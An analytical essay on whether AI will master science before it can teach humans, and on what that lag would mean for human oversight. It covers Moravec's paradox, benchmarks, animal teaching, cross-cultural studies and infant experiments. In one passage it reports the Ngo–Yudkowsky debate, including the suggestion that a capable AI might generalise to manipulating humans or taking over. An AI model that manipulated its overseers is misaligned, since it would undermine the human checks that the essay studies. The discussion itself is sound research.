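# Is Teaching Humans Especially Hard for AI, and What Follows for Oversight?

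## The argument that AI will master science before teaching

Oversight of AI means that people check, correct and decide on what AI systems do. This becomes harder when a system produces results that its overseers could not have produced, because someone or something must then teach the overseers enough to understand the work. One argument holds that AI will be slow to learn to do this teaching, because people teach using capacities that evolved over a very long time and machines will be slow to acquire them. On this view, AI will make discoveries faster than it can explain them.

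One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released in November 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. No human has read it through, as McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026). The computer's check may be enough for a number theorist deciding whether to rely on the theorem, but it doesn't help her judge whether the same method would solve a related problem. As Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the check establishes that the code proves the statement but does not explain the proof.

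### Telling, explaining, tutoring and teaching

Telling someone a result means only stating it, while explaining it also means saying why it holds and what it depends on. Both can be the same for every reader, as in a textbook. Teaching means adjusting one's behaviour to a learner so that the learner acquires knowledge or skill. Tutoring is one-to-one teaching that responds to what the learner says and does.

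Adjusting to the learner is the difficult part. It requires a learner model, which represents what the learner knows, what they mistakenly believe and what they will infer from an example. For example, a pupil who says that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 has added the numerators and denominators separately. A tutor who notices this will choose a different next step from one who notices only that the answer is wrong.

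A result can also be verified without being understood. Verifying it means establishing that it is correct, while understanding it means being able to explain why it holds, use it in new cases and notice when it fails to apply. For most of history mathematicians verified proofs by checking and rechecking them by hand, and Lean now shortens this work, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe a four-part check of the Riemann proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics.) Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some of them from third parties, passed the raw proof. Only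 vetting the statement required mathematical understanding, and only of what the hypothesis says.

### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human teaching rests on evolved capacities, such as working out what another person knows.
2. Skills that evolution shaped for a long time are hard to build into AI. Skills that it shaped little, science among them, are easier.
3. AI will therefore do science well before it teaches well.
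4. People who oversee AI depend on teaching to follow what it has found.
5. Oversight will therefore fall behind discovery.

Claim 3 is supposed to follow from 1 and 2, and claim 5 from 3 and 4. But AI could be better at science than at teaching for reasons unrelated to evolution, and then the worry about oversight would remain even if the biological claims were wrong.

"Teaches well" is also ambiguous. An AI might teach fractions well because it trained on thousands of human explanations of fractions and of the mistakes children make with them, yet still be poor at teaching a theorem that nobody has taught before. The conclusion about oversight concerns what people do not yet know. Success with school subjects is evidence against the general claim that machines cannot teach, but it is little evidence about teaching new knowledge, which matters most to an overseer.

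### Moravec's paradox

A well-known earlier version of the biological premise is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility remained difficult or impossible for them. He explained this by evolution, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. Abstract thought, in his view, is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

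Moravec was writing about seeing and walking. Extending his argument to teaching requires assuming that understanding another person's mind is like interpreting a visual scene, in that both abilities are old, mostly unconscious, and easy for us only because natural selection shaped them for so long.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, discussed the half of the premise that concerns science in a written debate in 2021. Ngo argued that evolution had optimised human brains very little for doing science, so it should be much easier to build an AI at Einstein's level in science than one equally good at things humans did evolve to do, such as taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo would overestimate the gap, because the two abilities share so much underlying machinery. He thought people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they once applied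 to hand axes and to one another, so a system good enough at theorems might well generalise to manipulating humans.

If Yudkowsky is right, AI could learn to teach soon after it masters science, since a system that can manipulate people already has a fair model of them. But he also treated explanation as a separate difficulty. He found it extremely attractive to imagine an AI that could avert catastrophe just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans. When Ngo guessed that science is harder than theorem-proving partly because people must be able to read and judge its solutions, Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

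### Was the paradox ever tested?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, has never been tested. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes what a test would look like: take a sample of tasks, rate each for its difficulty to people and to machines, and plot one against the other. Researchers have in effect looked only at tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as soccer, which is easy for people and hard for robots, and web search, which machines do better. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, do not interest researchers, and tasks that defeat both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, offer them little to work on. Leaving out these two groups produces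 a negative correlation, whether or not one exists across tasks in general.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. A machine may not be able to acquire abstract reasoning without the evolutionarily older skill of common sense. He points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

Part of the essay has aged badly. Narayanan, writing no later than January 2026, described AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research as "still very much unsolved". By the end of that year AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His speculation about what limits machine reasoning has held up rather well. He suggested it might be a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate feedback on which attempts are good, and in mathematics a computer can provide that feedback.

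The same idea can support premise 3 without relying on evolution. A proof checker can grade an attempted proof automatically, but nobody knows whether a lesson worked until a learner has tried the material alone, perhaps weeks later. AI would then lag at teaching because feedback on teaching is slow and scarce, and the lag would shrink as developers collected more feedback. The evolutionary version gives less reason to expect the lag to shrink.

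*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, comes fairly close to the plot Narayanan asked for. It is a benchmark of 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expenses claim across several applications. Its designers sorted the jobs by the time a skilled person would need, and separately by the average partial score of five AI models. Jobs that take people longer were more often hard for the models, which is the opposite of what we would see if difficulty simply ran in reverse. Of the jobs in the hardest human category, 76.3% were also hard for the models, against 44.4% of those in the easiest. Still, only 11.1% of the jobs that people find easy were easy for the models, and Moravec would have recognized some of the reasons. In one task, a pop-up window kept drifting, so the model clicked where it had been a moment earlier. But the designers chose jobs that would expose weaknesses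 in AI agents, so Narayanan's complaint about selection applies to this sample as well.

Narrower tests from the same months suggest that the paradox still applied to vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the small tasks that economists use in experiments, and found perfect scores on addition but weak performance on visual search, such as counting zeros.

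Teaching depends more on theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and want, than on sight, and the evidence for Moravec's paradox is weaker here. *CogToM* (2026) compared models' accuracy on many kinds of theory-of-mind task with the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. For most kinds of task the two figures were close. In one cluster the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged between 30% and 80%, which *CogToM* interprets as a sign of Moravec's paradox. That may be right, but the cluster covers a minority of the tasks, and the lowest scores came from a group labelled "Percept", which suggests the models' familiar difficulty with perception more than a general inability to represent other minds.

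### A narrower version of the paradox

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI defends a narrower version of the paradox. He argues that a skill is hard for AI to reproduce only if it is old and getting better at it brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of research early, because research meets neither condition. Basic communication is old, but he thinks it faced little selection until human culture took off, because being good at it is of little use when everyone around you is bad at it.

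Erdil also proposes that small differences in ability between people are a rough sign of heavy selection. A heavily selected skill feels easy because almost everybody has it. When the best people far outperform the median, selection has probably been weaker and automation should come sooner. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied this reasoning, along with three related factors, to some 19,000 job tasks. Management, STEM and the sciences ranked as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least, with teaching at neither extreme. AI models scored the tasks, so the index shows what the theory implies but cannot confirm it.

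This is the most careful defence of premise 2, but it does not obviously show that teaching is hard for AI. Erdil thinks evolution neglected communication, and teaching is a form of communication. He also remarks in passing that teachers' jobs do not require complex perception or motor skills. His sign of heavy selection gives mixed results for teaching. Nearly any adult can show a toddler how to hold a spoon, which suggests that selection has made people about equally good at it. If gifted algebra teachers are far better than ordinary ones, teaching algebra looks more like chess, and what an overseer needs to learn from an AI is surely closer to algebra than to holding a spoon.

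### What would count for and against each premise

**Evolved capacities (premise 1).** The premise would be stronger if people in every society taught, if children began teaching early and without instruction, and if other animals rarely taught. Large differences between societies, or signs that children learn to teach from their own teachers, would weaken it. Erdil argues that a genome of about 3 billion base pairs is far too small to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so evolution can at most have supplied instincts and a good way of learning. Even an evolved ability to teach would then depend heavily on experience, which a machine might get from data.

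**Old skills are hard for AI (premise 2).** The best support would be a fair sample of tasks in which skills that evolved earlier were harder for machines, even when the tasks had equally plentiful training data and equally quick feedback. If the pattern disappeared in that comparison, data and feedback would be the better explanation.

**Science before teaching (premise 3).** Anecdotes that support this premise are easy to find. In August 2026 Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written". But the writing in a single paper might reflect haste, and explaining a result to specialists is very different from teaching.

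Better evidence comes from measuring the learning gain, which is the change in a learner's unaided score from before teaching to after it. The score must be unaided because a pupil using an AI can score well without learning anything. The strongest design is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people or groups to conditions by chance, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 200 pupils to decide whether the pupil gets an AI tutor or ordinary lessons. Both groups average 50 marks at the start. At the end, working alone, the tutored pupils average 62 and the others 57. The learning gains are 12 and 7 marks, so the AI tutor has added 5 marks more than ordinary lessons.

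A five-mark gain may be large on one test and small on another, so researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If the SD is 10 marks, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move an average pupil above about 69% of the comparison group.

If AI tutors matched good human tutors in such trials, that would be strong evidence against the premise as it applies to established knowledge. Testing the premise for new knowledge would require material that only the machine had worked out.

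**Overseers depend on teaching (premise 4).** Whether this is true depends on the decisions overseers face. Matthew Carter, in Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, observes that people trust chess engines whose moves they cannot follow, because the engines are unquestionably better players. Every chess game ends with a result, but a proposed safety measure for an AI system may offer no such result until it is too late. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, value traditional proofs because a reader can in principle check one without trusting anybody else. A certificate cannot replace that. Experiments would support the premise if people who understood an AI's result caught errors that people with only a certificate or a track record missed, and would weaken it if both groups decided equally well.

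**Oversight falls behind (premise 5).** For slow teaching to lead to this, discoveries would also have to arrive faster than people could absorb them, in areas where checking a result cannot replace understanding it, and the available aids would have to fail. These include scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from AI. If human judges with such help stayed accurate as the gap in capability grew, the conclusion would be wrong even if AI never became a good teacher.

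## Field studies of teaching in animals and across human societies

The argument's first premise is that human teaching rests on evolved capacities, such as working out what another person knows. Studies of other species can test part of this premise. If animals with little grasp of one another's minds can teach, then teaching in general does not require theory of mind, and the premise can apply only to a particular kind of teaching.

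For a long time, researchers could not run this test because they defined teaching in a way that, in practice, excluded other animals. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) recount in *Lessons from animal teaching* that early researchers took the schoolteacher as their model and required that a teacher intend to educate, which is hard to establish in an animal.

### The functional definition

Biologists now mostly use a definition that Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992). It has three conditions, all of which an observer can check:

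1. The teacher changes its behaviour only when an inexperienced animal is present.
2. The change costs the teacher something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
3. As a result, the pupil learns something sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned.

The definition does not require intention or theory of mind. Caro and Hauser argued that a teacher need not be sensitive to the pupil's changing skills either, because natural selection could favour guided instruction without such sensitivity. An animal could therefore qualify while treating every pupil alike, which is less than most people mean by teaching.

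The definition may still be too loose in another respect. A parent uses time and energy to feed its young, and the young may learn what to eat, but the behaviour probably evolved to feed them. Hoppitt and colleagues would count such cases as teaching only if there were evidence that selection had shaped the behaviour to promote learning.

When Caro and Hauser wrote, they had only two compelling examples, cheetahs and domestic cats. Mothers of both species bring dead, disabled or intact prey back to their young, depending on how old the young are. Neither case clearly met all three conditions.

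### Meerkats, ants and babblers

Much better evidence came in 2006 from wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert, which eat scorpions and other difficult prey. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe of the University of Cambridge saw adults feed pups more than 2,000 times. Adults normally eat prey as soon as they catch it. Around young pups, they typically killed or disabled it, sometimes by removing a scorpion's sting, and then carried it to a pup. Sohn's *Feeding School for Meerkats* reports that young pups received live prey 65% of the time and older pups 90%. The adults spent time watching pups handle the prey and risked losing it. When prey escaped, they caught it and brought it back about a quarter of the time.

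To test whether the pups were learning, the researchers fed one group live, stingless scorpions for three days and another group hard-boiled eggs. Afterwards, all the scorpion-trained pups could catch and kill a live scorpion, while only a third of the egg-fed pups could grab one. According to Hoppitt and colleagues, pups that practised on live scorpions also outperformed siblings that received dead ones, so the benefit came from practice, not just from knowing what a scorpion is.

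The researchers also tested how adults decide what to bring. They played recordings of older pups begging to groups whose pups were still young, and the adults brought live prey that those pups could not handle. Recordings of young pups had the opposite effect on groups with older ones. The adults were mainly responding to the sound of the call, which changes with age, without assessing what a pup could do. They did adjust a little to performance, for example by disabling prey further when a pup struggled. But a simple rule, to bring livelier prey when the begging sounds older, does most of what a human teacher would do by thinking about the pupil, and it works because a pup's skill rises predictably with age. "The whole point is that meerkats teach, despite not being clever," Thornton told Discover Wildlife for *Can animals teach?*

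Some ants respond to their pupils more closely than meerkats do. *Teaching in tandem-running ants* (2006), by Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson, describes how a *Temnothorax albipennis* ant that has found food leads a nestmate to it. The leader runs ahead quickly only after the follower taps it with its antennae, and the follower repeatedly stops to turn in loops, as if looking around. Richardson filmed laboratory colonies with sugar about 15 centimetres from the nest. Leaders took four times as long to reach it with a follower as they did alone, according to Science News' *Little Professor*. Followers found the food sooner than ants that searched by themselves. They also take a straighter path home than the leader took on its own first return, which is indirect evidence that they learn the route.

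Ants can also carry a nestmate to the destination. Carrying is quicker, but the passenger usually travels upside down and facing backwards, so it almost certainly learns nothing about the route. When ants of a related group move to a new nest, they lead nestmates there at first and switch to carrying once enough workers have arrived. They probably start with the slower method because it spreads knowledge of the route.

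Pied babblers, an African bird species, teach their nestlings the meaning of a call. Adults use energy to make this "purr" call just before they feed the nestlings. When experimenters gave nestlings extra pairings of the call with food, the birds learned to respond to it earlier. Adults later use the same call to lead young birds to food and away from danger.

Some researchers dispute that all of these cases are teaching. Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006), in *Social learning*, asked how the ants' behaviour differs from other forms of communication. They would reserve the word "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, and would say that an ant leading another to food is telling it a fact. Meerkats would still count as teachers because their pups acquire a skill, but the ants would not. Hoppitt and colleagues object that the same standard would reclassify much of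 human teaching as telling. Even if that is true, the stricter standard suits the question of oversight better, because an overseer who has only received a fact from an AI cannot judge the reasoning behind it.

### Chimpanzees and their tools

In 2008 Hoppitt and colleagues listed teaching as absent in chimpanzees, although ants teach. This suggested that intelligence does not determine how much a species teaches, but later fieldwork has cast doubt on the claim that chimpanzees don't teach.

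Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, used remote cameras at termite nests in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo. Chimpanzees there make brush-tipped probes from plant stems to fish for termites. The researchers found 96 probe transfers in 224 hours of video. Where the view was good enough to compare the 30 seconds before and after a transfer, donors, nearly all of them mothers, ate termites 2.7 fewer times on average after giving up a probe, and the young recipients ate 2.8 more times. Some mothers reduced this loss by planning ahead. On 11 occasions a mother split her probe lengthwise and kept half, and on four a mother had brought a spare.

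The evidence for learning is much weaker for the chimpanzees than for the meerkats. A young chimpanzee with a good probe will catch more termites than one without, whether or not it has learned anything. To show that the transfers improve learning, researchers would have to follow the youngsters for years and compare those that received more tools with those that received fewer. The recipient also initiated all 96 transfers.

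Comparing two chimpanzee populations strengthens the case for teaching. At Gombe, in Tanzania, chimpanzees fish for termites with a single kind of tool that they can make from many materials. At Goualougo they use several kinds in sequence and make them from particular plants. The young begged for tools about equally at both sites, but transfers were three times as frequent at Goualougo, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Chimpanzees more likely to share tools, teach skills when task is complex*. Musgrave, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching varies with task complexity in wild chimpanzees*, found that mothers at Gombe usually refused and that only mothers at Goualougo moved to help the youngster take the tool. If mothers gave up tools only to stop the begging, they would have no obvious reason to do so more often where the task is harder, although the two populations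 may differ in other ways.

The most recent study reports more modest results. In *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026) filmed chimpanzees fishing for algae, ants and termites at Dindefelo, in Senegal. They recorded 33 transfers. In 17, the recipient picked up a tool, or a piece of one, that another chimpanzee had abandoned or dropped. In 13, the owner let the recipient take it, and two were thefts. In the remaining case, a mother named Soukki left her stick in an ant nest, fetched her infant, who had wandered off, and brought her back. The infant pulled out the stick and ate the ants.

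Sánchez-Megías and colleagues conclude that the tool transfers, except those of abandoned tools, are a type of teaching. Owners used tools less afterwards and recipients used them more, though each comparison includes at most 11 transfers. Most of what they saw seems better described as tolerance, because ten of the 33 recipients were adults and at least four transfers went from offspring to mother, which would be unusual for teaching.

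### Do apes know what others don't know?

None of these cases requires the teacher to represent what the pupil knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested for that ability directly. Three male bonobos each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups while a second person, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier. In half of the test trials the barrier had a window, so the partner saw where the food went, and in the other half it was solid. The partner then waited ten seconds before choosing a cup, and the bonobo could point during that time. Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind.

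The bonobos pointed sooner when their partner had not seen the food being hidden, and the odds that they would point were about three and a half times as high. One of them also took part in a control test and pointed less when nobody was there, which suggests he was not just reaching for the food.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos may have learned from rewards. In the practice trials, a partner who had watched the hiding always found the food, so the bonobos learned that pointing was unnecessary. With the solid barrier, a bonobo that did not point got food only about one time in three, which alone could have encouraged pointing. Amanda Royka and Laurie Santos also object that a bonobo might point because it wants the food and has no idea whether the partner will find it, without representing the partner as ignorant.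 Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, still prefer their own interpretation but agree that their experiment cannot rule this one out.

The bonobos were not teaching under Caro and Hauser's definition, because they got the food. The experiment still matters for the argument that teaching is hard for AI because it is ancient, since that argument is stronger if the bonobos did recognise ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye think that this ability is probably ancient and that humans share it with other apes. Tauzin thinks that communicating on the basis of what others know may be specific to humans. If Tauzin is right, this part of human teaching is only a few million years old, far younger than vision, and the claim that old skills are the hard ones for AI applies to it less well.

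### Why teaching is rare

Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, built a mathematical model to explain why so few species teach. In the model, only some animals carry a gene for teaching. A young animal can learn a useful skill by itself or from an older role model. Role models with the gene teach the skill, while the young can only copy those without it. Teaching succeeds more often than copying but takes the teacher time or energy.

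The gene spreads only if its carriers do better than other animals. They can do better because role models tend to be relatives, so a youngster with the gene is more likely to have a role model that teaches. While teachers are still rare, the gene raises a youngster's chance of learning the skill by roughly

r × i × (T − S)

Here r is the relatedness between youngster and role model, i is the share of adults that have the skill, T is the chance that teaching succeeds and S is the chance that copying succeeds. The table shows the result for three skills, with numbers chosen for illustration. In each case r is 0.5, as for a parent and child, and T is 0.9.

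| Skill | Copying succeeds (S) | Adults with the skill (i) | Extra chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.85 ≈ 0.01 |

Teaching adds little when a skill is easy, because the young would pick it up anyway, or when it is very hard, because hardly any adult has it to pass on. Teaching is likely to be worthwhile only for skills between these extremes, and that range is usually narrow. This would explain why animals that teach tend to teach one thing. Meerkats, for example, teach pups to handle prey but not which foods to eat. It would also explain why chimpanzees, which are very good at learning by watching, teach so little, and why the teaching they do involves difficult tools.

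Fogarty and colleagues argue that humans escape this limit because our knowledge accumulates. When they extended the model by adding a second skill that improves on the first, the advantage of teaching was at least as large as before across almost all plausible parameter values. Over generations, a human group builds up valuable skills that no individual could work out alone, so adults have something to pass on that children could not easily get any other way.

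The model is deliberately simple, with an infinite population and a single gene, and Fogarty and colleagues did not have enough field data to fit it to any species. It also does not cover some known behaviour, such as that of unrelated male meerkats, which join a group and sometimes teach its pups. But if the model is even roughly right, the rarity of teaching in nature is poor evidence that teaching is hard to build. Chimpanzees would lack it mostly because it seldom brought them a net benefit, and the trade-offs for an AI developer are quite different.

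### Do people teach in every society?

If human teaching is an evolved capacity, people everywhere should do it, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Hewlett and Roulette (2016) report in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* that cognitive psychologists and evolutionary biologists tend to regard teaching as universal, while some anthropologists and cultural psychologists say it is rare in small-scale societies and may be a recent invention of rich Western ones.

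David Lancy, an anthropologist who studies childhood and a prominent sceptic, finds little deliberate instruction in many societies, where children learn mostly by watching and joining in. Some of the observations collected by Hoppitt and colleagues support him. One study of the !Kung, who were hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, found that adults gave infants minimal instruction in handling objects. Weavers in Iranian tribal groups pass on complicated rug patterns in near silence, and learners mostly just watch them work.

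Researchers who looked for subtler behaviour have found more teaching. Hewlett and Roulette analysed videotapes of infants among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, and saw several kinds of teaching. One was natural pedagogy, in which an adult uses signals such as eye contact to show a child that a demonstration is meant for them. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, a review of this research, reports that children in two foraging societies, the Hadza of Tanzania and the BaYaka of the Congo Basin, receive more teaching from one another than from adults, although adults play a prominent part in teaching complex tasks such as spear hunting.

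The two sides disagree partly about what "teaching" means. Boyette and Hewlett count any behaviour that a person modifies to enhance another's learning, unless it is a by-product of another activity. Davis (2021) notes that Lancy's definition is more structured. A father who hands his daughter a small digging stick and leaves her to use it could be teaching under Boyette and Hewlett's definition but not under Lancy's. Michelle Kline, who has reviewed the dispute, traces it to deep theoretical differences between fields. Boyette and Hewlett's definition is in one way looser than even the one biologists use for ants, because it doesn't require that the behaviour put the teacher at a disadvantage or that there be proof the pupil learned.

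The evidence that teaching is universal is therefore strongest for its simplest forms, such as providing a tool or an opportunity to practise. *The cultural evolution of teaching* associates abstract verbal explanation with formal schooling, and hands-on teaching with the practical skills that foragers and small farmers need. An overseer trying to follow an AI's proof needs abstract explanation, the kind of teaching that varies most between societies. This variation counts somewhat against the idea that the ability to explain abstractly evolved fully formed, though schools may well build on abilities that evolved for simpler lessons.

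Field studies cannot settle how much of the human ability to teach is inborn, because every adult researchers observe was taught by other people while growing up. But the animal cases rule out the broad version of the first premise. An ant can teach without theory of mind, and a programmer could write the meerkats' rule in a few lines of code. Neither animal could teach a new subject, or notice that a pupil had misunderstood and try a different explanation. If evolution gave people an advantage over machines, that advantage must lie in this flexibility.

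## Experiments with children as pupils and as teachers

Psychologists study children to find out how much of the ability to teach is inborn, because children have had less time to learn. Some experiments treat the child as the pupil and others as the teacher, and the roles require different abilities. A teacher has to notice errors, keep track of what the pupil can do and decide what to show next. A pupil has to recognise that a message is meant for her, work out what it refers to and draw the right lesson from it.

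An AI that teaches people needs only the teacher's abilities. Its human pupils already have the abilities needed to learn from a teacher, whether they were born with them or learned them. Evidence that babies are born ready to be taught therefore does little to show that teaching will be hard for AI.

### Natural pedagogy

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that babies are indeed born ready to be taught. Their theory, natural pedagogy, is mainly about the pupil. It begins with ostensive cues, which are signals such as eye contact or calling a name that tell someone a message is meant for them. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, divide the theory into three claims:

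1. Infants are sensitive to ostensive cues.
2. After such a cue, they expect the adult to refer to something, for example by pointing at it.
3. They take what the adult conveys as information about a whole kind of thing. A baby who is shown how one cup works would expect to have learned something about cups.

*Meaning as mentalization* lists three cues that infants may recognise by four or five months: eye contact, turn-taking, and infant-directed speech (the sing-song voice adults use with babies). In *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, Csibra argues that babies can detect that someone means to communicate before they have any access to the content of the message. If so, a baby can start learning from a teacher without working out what the teacher is thinking.

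In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, Senju and Csibra (2008) tested whether ostensive cues make babies look where an adult looks. They showed 40 six-month-olds videos of a woman sitting at a table with a toy on either side of her. She began by looking down and ended by turning towards one of the toys, but the part in between differed across four groups of ten babies. For one group, she looked into the camera and raised her eyebrows. Another group instead saw a moving cartoon over her head, which held their attention on the same spot for about as long. The other two groups saw the cartoon and heard a voice say "Hello", one in infant-directed speech and the other in a flat adult tone.

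An eye-tracker recorded which toy each baby looked at first after the woman turned. Each baby's score was

(c − i) / (c + i)

where c is the number of trials in which the baby first looked at the same toy as the woman, and i is the number in which the baby first looked at the other one. A baby who looked at the same toy four times and the other toy once would score (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, while one who looked at random would score about 0. The scores were reliably above zero after eye contact and after the infant-directed "Hello". They were not after the cartoon alone or the flat "Hello". Groups of ten are small, though, and the researchers had to leave out another 21 babies, mostly for inattention.

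Two other experiments seemed to show that ostensive cues affect what babies learn as well as where they look. *Social cognition* describes one in which infants saw someone turn on a light by touching a box with their head. The infants quickly learned to do the same if the demonstration began with eye contact, but hardly any did without it.

The other experiment, which Yoon, Johnson and Csibra published in 2008, bears on the claim about kinds. Nine-month-olds watched a woman either greet them and point at an object, or talk without looking at them and reach for it. Screens then hid the object, and when they opened, it was unchanged, had moved, or had been replaced by a different one. Babies tend to look longer at what surprises them, and these babies looked longer at a different object after the greeting and at a moved one after the reach. Yoon and colleagues concluded that babies who have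 been addressed remember what an object is, which they need to learn about its kind, at the expense of remembering where it was.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

The 2008 memory result is especially important to the theory because greater attention alone would not obviously explain it, since a baby who was simply more alert should remember both the object and its place. But the result has not replicated well.

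In *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues tried twice to repeat the 2008 study, registering their plans in advance. In the first attempt, the babies' first looks were longer when the object was different than when it was unchanged, whichever video they had seen. Only six of the 24 babies showed the original pattern. Csibra then pointed out differences from the original procedure, one of which arose because the 2008 paper had misreported how long the screens stayed closed. The second attempt corrected these differences and found no memory effect. The lengths of the babies' first looks were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

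In the second attempt, the researchers could use data from only 24 of the 79 babies they tested, mostly because the others became fussy or looked away while the object was hidden. They suggest the method may be insensitive. But only the original of the six experiments of this type they compared, including their own two, found the full pattern. Three others, two of them with adults, found a weaker pattern, in which being addressed seemed to disrupt memory for the object's location.

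The gaze-following result has a more mixed record. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) showed six-month-olds a woman who shivered while looking down and then turned towards an object. The babies followed her gaze although she had not addressed them. The researchers concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false" and that anything sufficiently attention-grabbing would have the same effect.

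Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied in *For the record* that this conclusion depended on a lenient statistical test. They argued that under the stricter test used in 2008, babies had reliably followed the woman's gaze only after eye contact. They also objected that each baby had seen several kinds of video, so a greeting in one could have affected the baby's response to the next. That objection became much weaker in 2018, when some of the same researchers showed different kinds of video to separate groups, 94 six-month-olds in all, and again found gaze following without ostensive cues.

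Other results favour Csibra. According to *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, researchers replicated the 2008 finding with babies of five to seven months in Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation. This suggests that the finding does not depend entirely on Western parenting. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* briefly reviews this work and describes the evidence as consistent for infant-directed speech but mixed for eye contact.

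Babies can also follow someone's gaze without learning much from it. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (Michel and Thiele, 2025) describes experiments by Okumura and colleagues in which a woman looked at nine-month-olds before turning to one of two objects. The babies followed her gaze whether or not she added something eye-catching, such as shaking her head. But they remembered the object better only if she had spoken to them in infant-directed speech. This supports a modest version of natural pedagogy, in which addressing a baby helps it learn even if the baby would follow the gaze anyway.

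Even the modest version has problems. Michel and Thiele point out that eye contact alone improved memory in several other experiments. When mothers presented objects to their nine-month-olds more naturally, with either all the usual cues or none, the babies' memory for the objects did not differ. And in one experiment, nine-month-olds remembered an object better after watching two other people look at it together. Nobody had addressed the baby, so natural pedagogy does not obviously explain the improvement.

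*Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures* (Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, covers 809 nine-month-olds in Sweden, Bhutan, Zimbabwe and a refugee camp in Uganda. On average, a baby followed the adult's gaze to the right object in 3.4 trials and looked at the wrong one in 2.1. The babies did about equally well in every country, and their mothers' depression or experience of war made no detectable difference. Some of the researchers had argued that gaze following depends on good interactions with a healthy mother, but they changed their minds after seeing these data. But the adult looked into the camera at the start of every video, so the study cannot show whether babies need that cue.

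Gaze following could be learned rather than inborn. A baby anywhere in the world who looks where adults look will often see something interesting, and that reward could teach the habit. Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence for natural pedagogy theory*, found evidence that infants learn gaze following through reinforcement.

### Teaching as a cultural invention

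The psychologist Cecilia Heyes is a leading critic of natural pedagogy. In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, she and the anthropologists Eva Brandl and Ruth Mace argue that babies' supposed adaptations for being taught are older and more general. Many species that do not teach pay attention to eye contact, and rats and some young birds like others to respond to what they do. Heyes thinks this liking for responsive company evolved for social bonding.

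She and her colleagues similarly argue that the human ability to teach is a "cognitive gadget", which children assemble from older mental abilities by taking part in teaching. They compare it to reading, which is complex, specialised, mostly automatic once learned, and found only in humans, yet is a product of culture. Teaching could have all these features and still not be an instinct.

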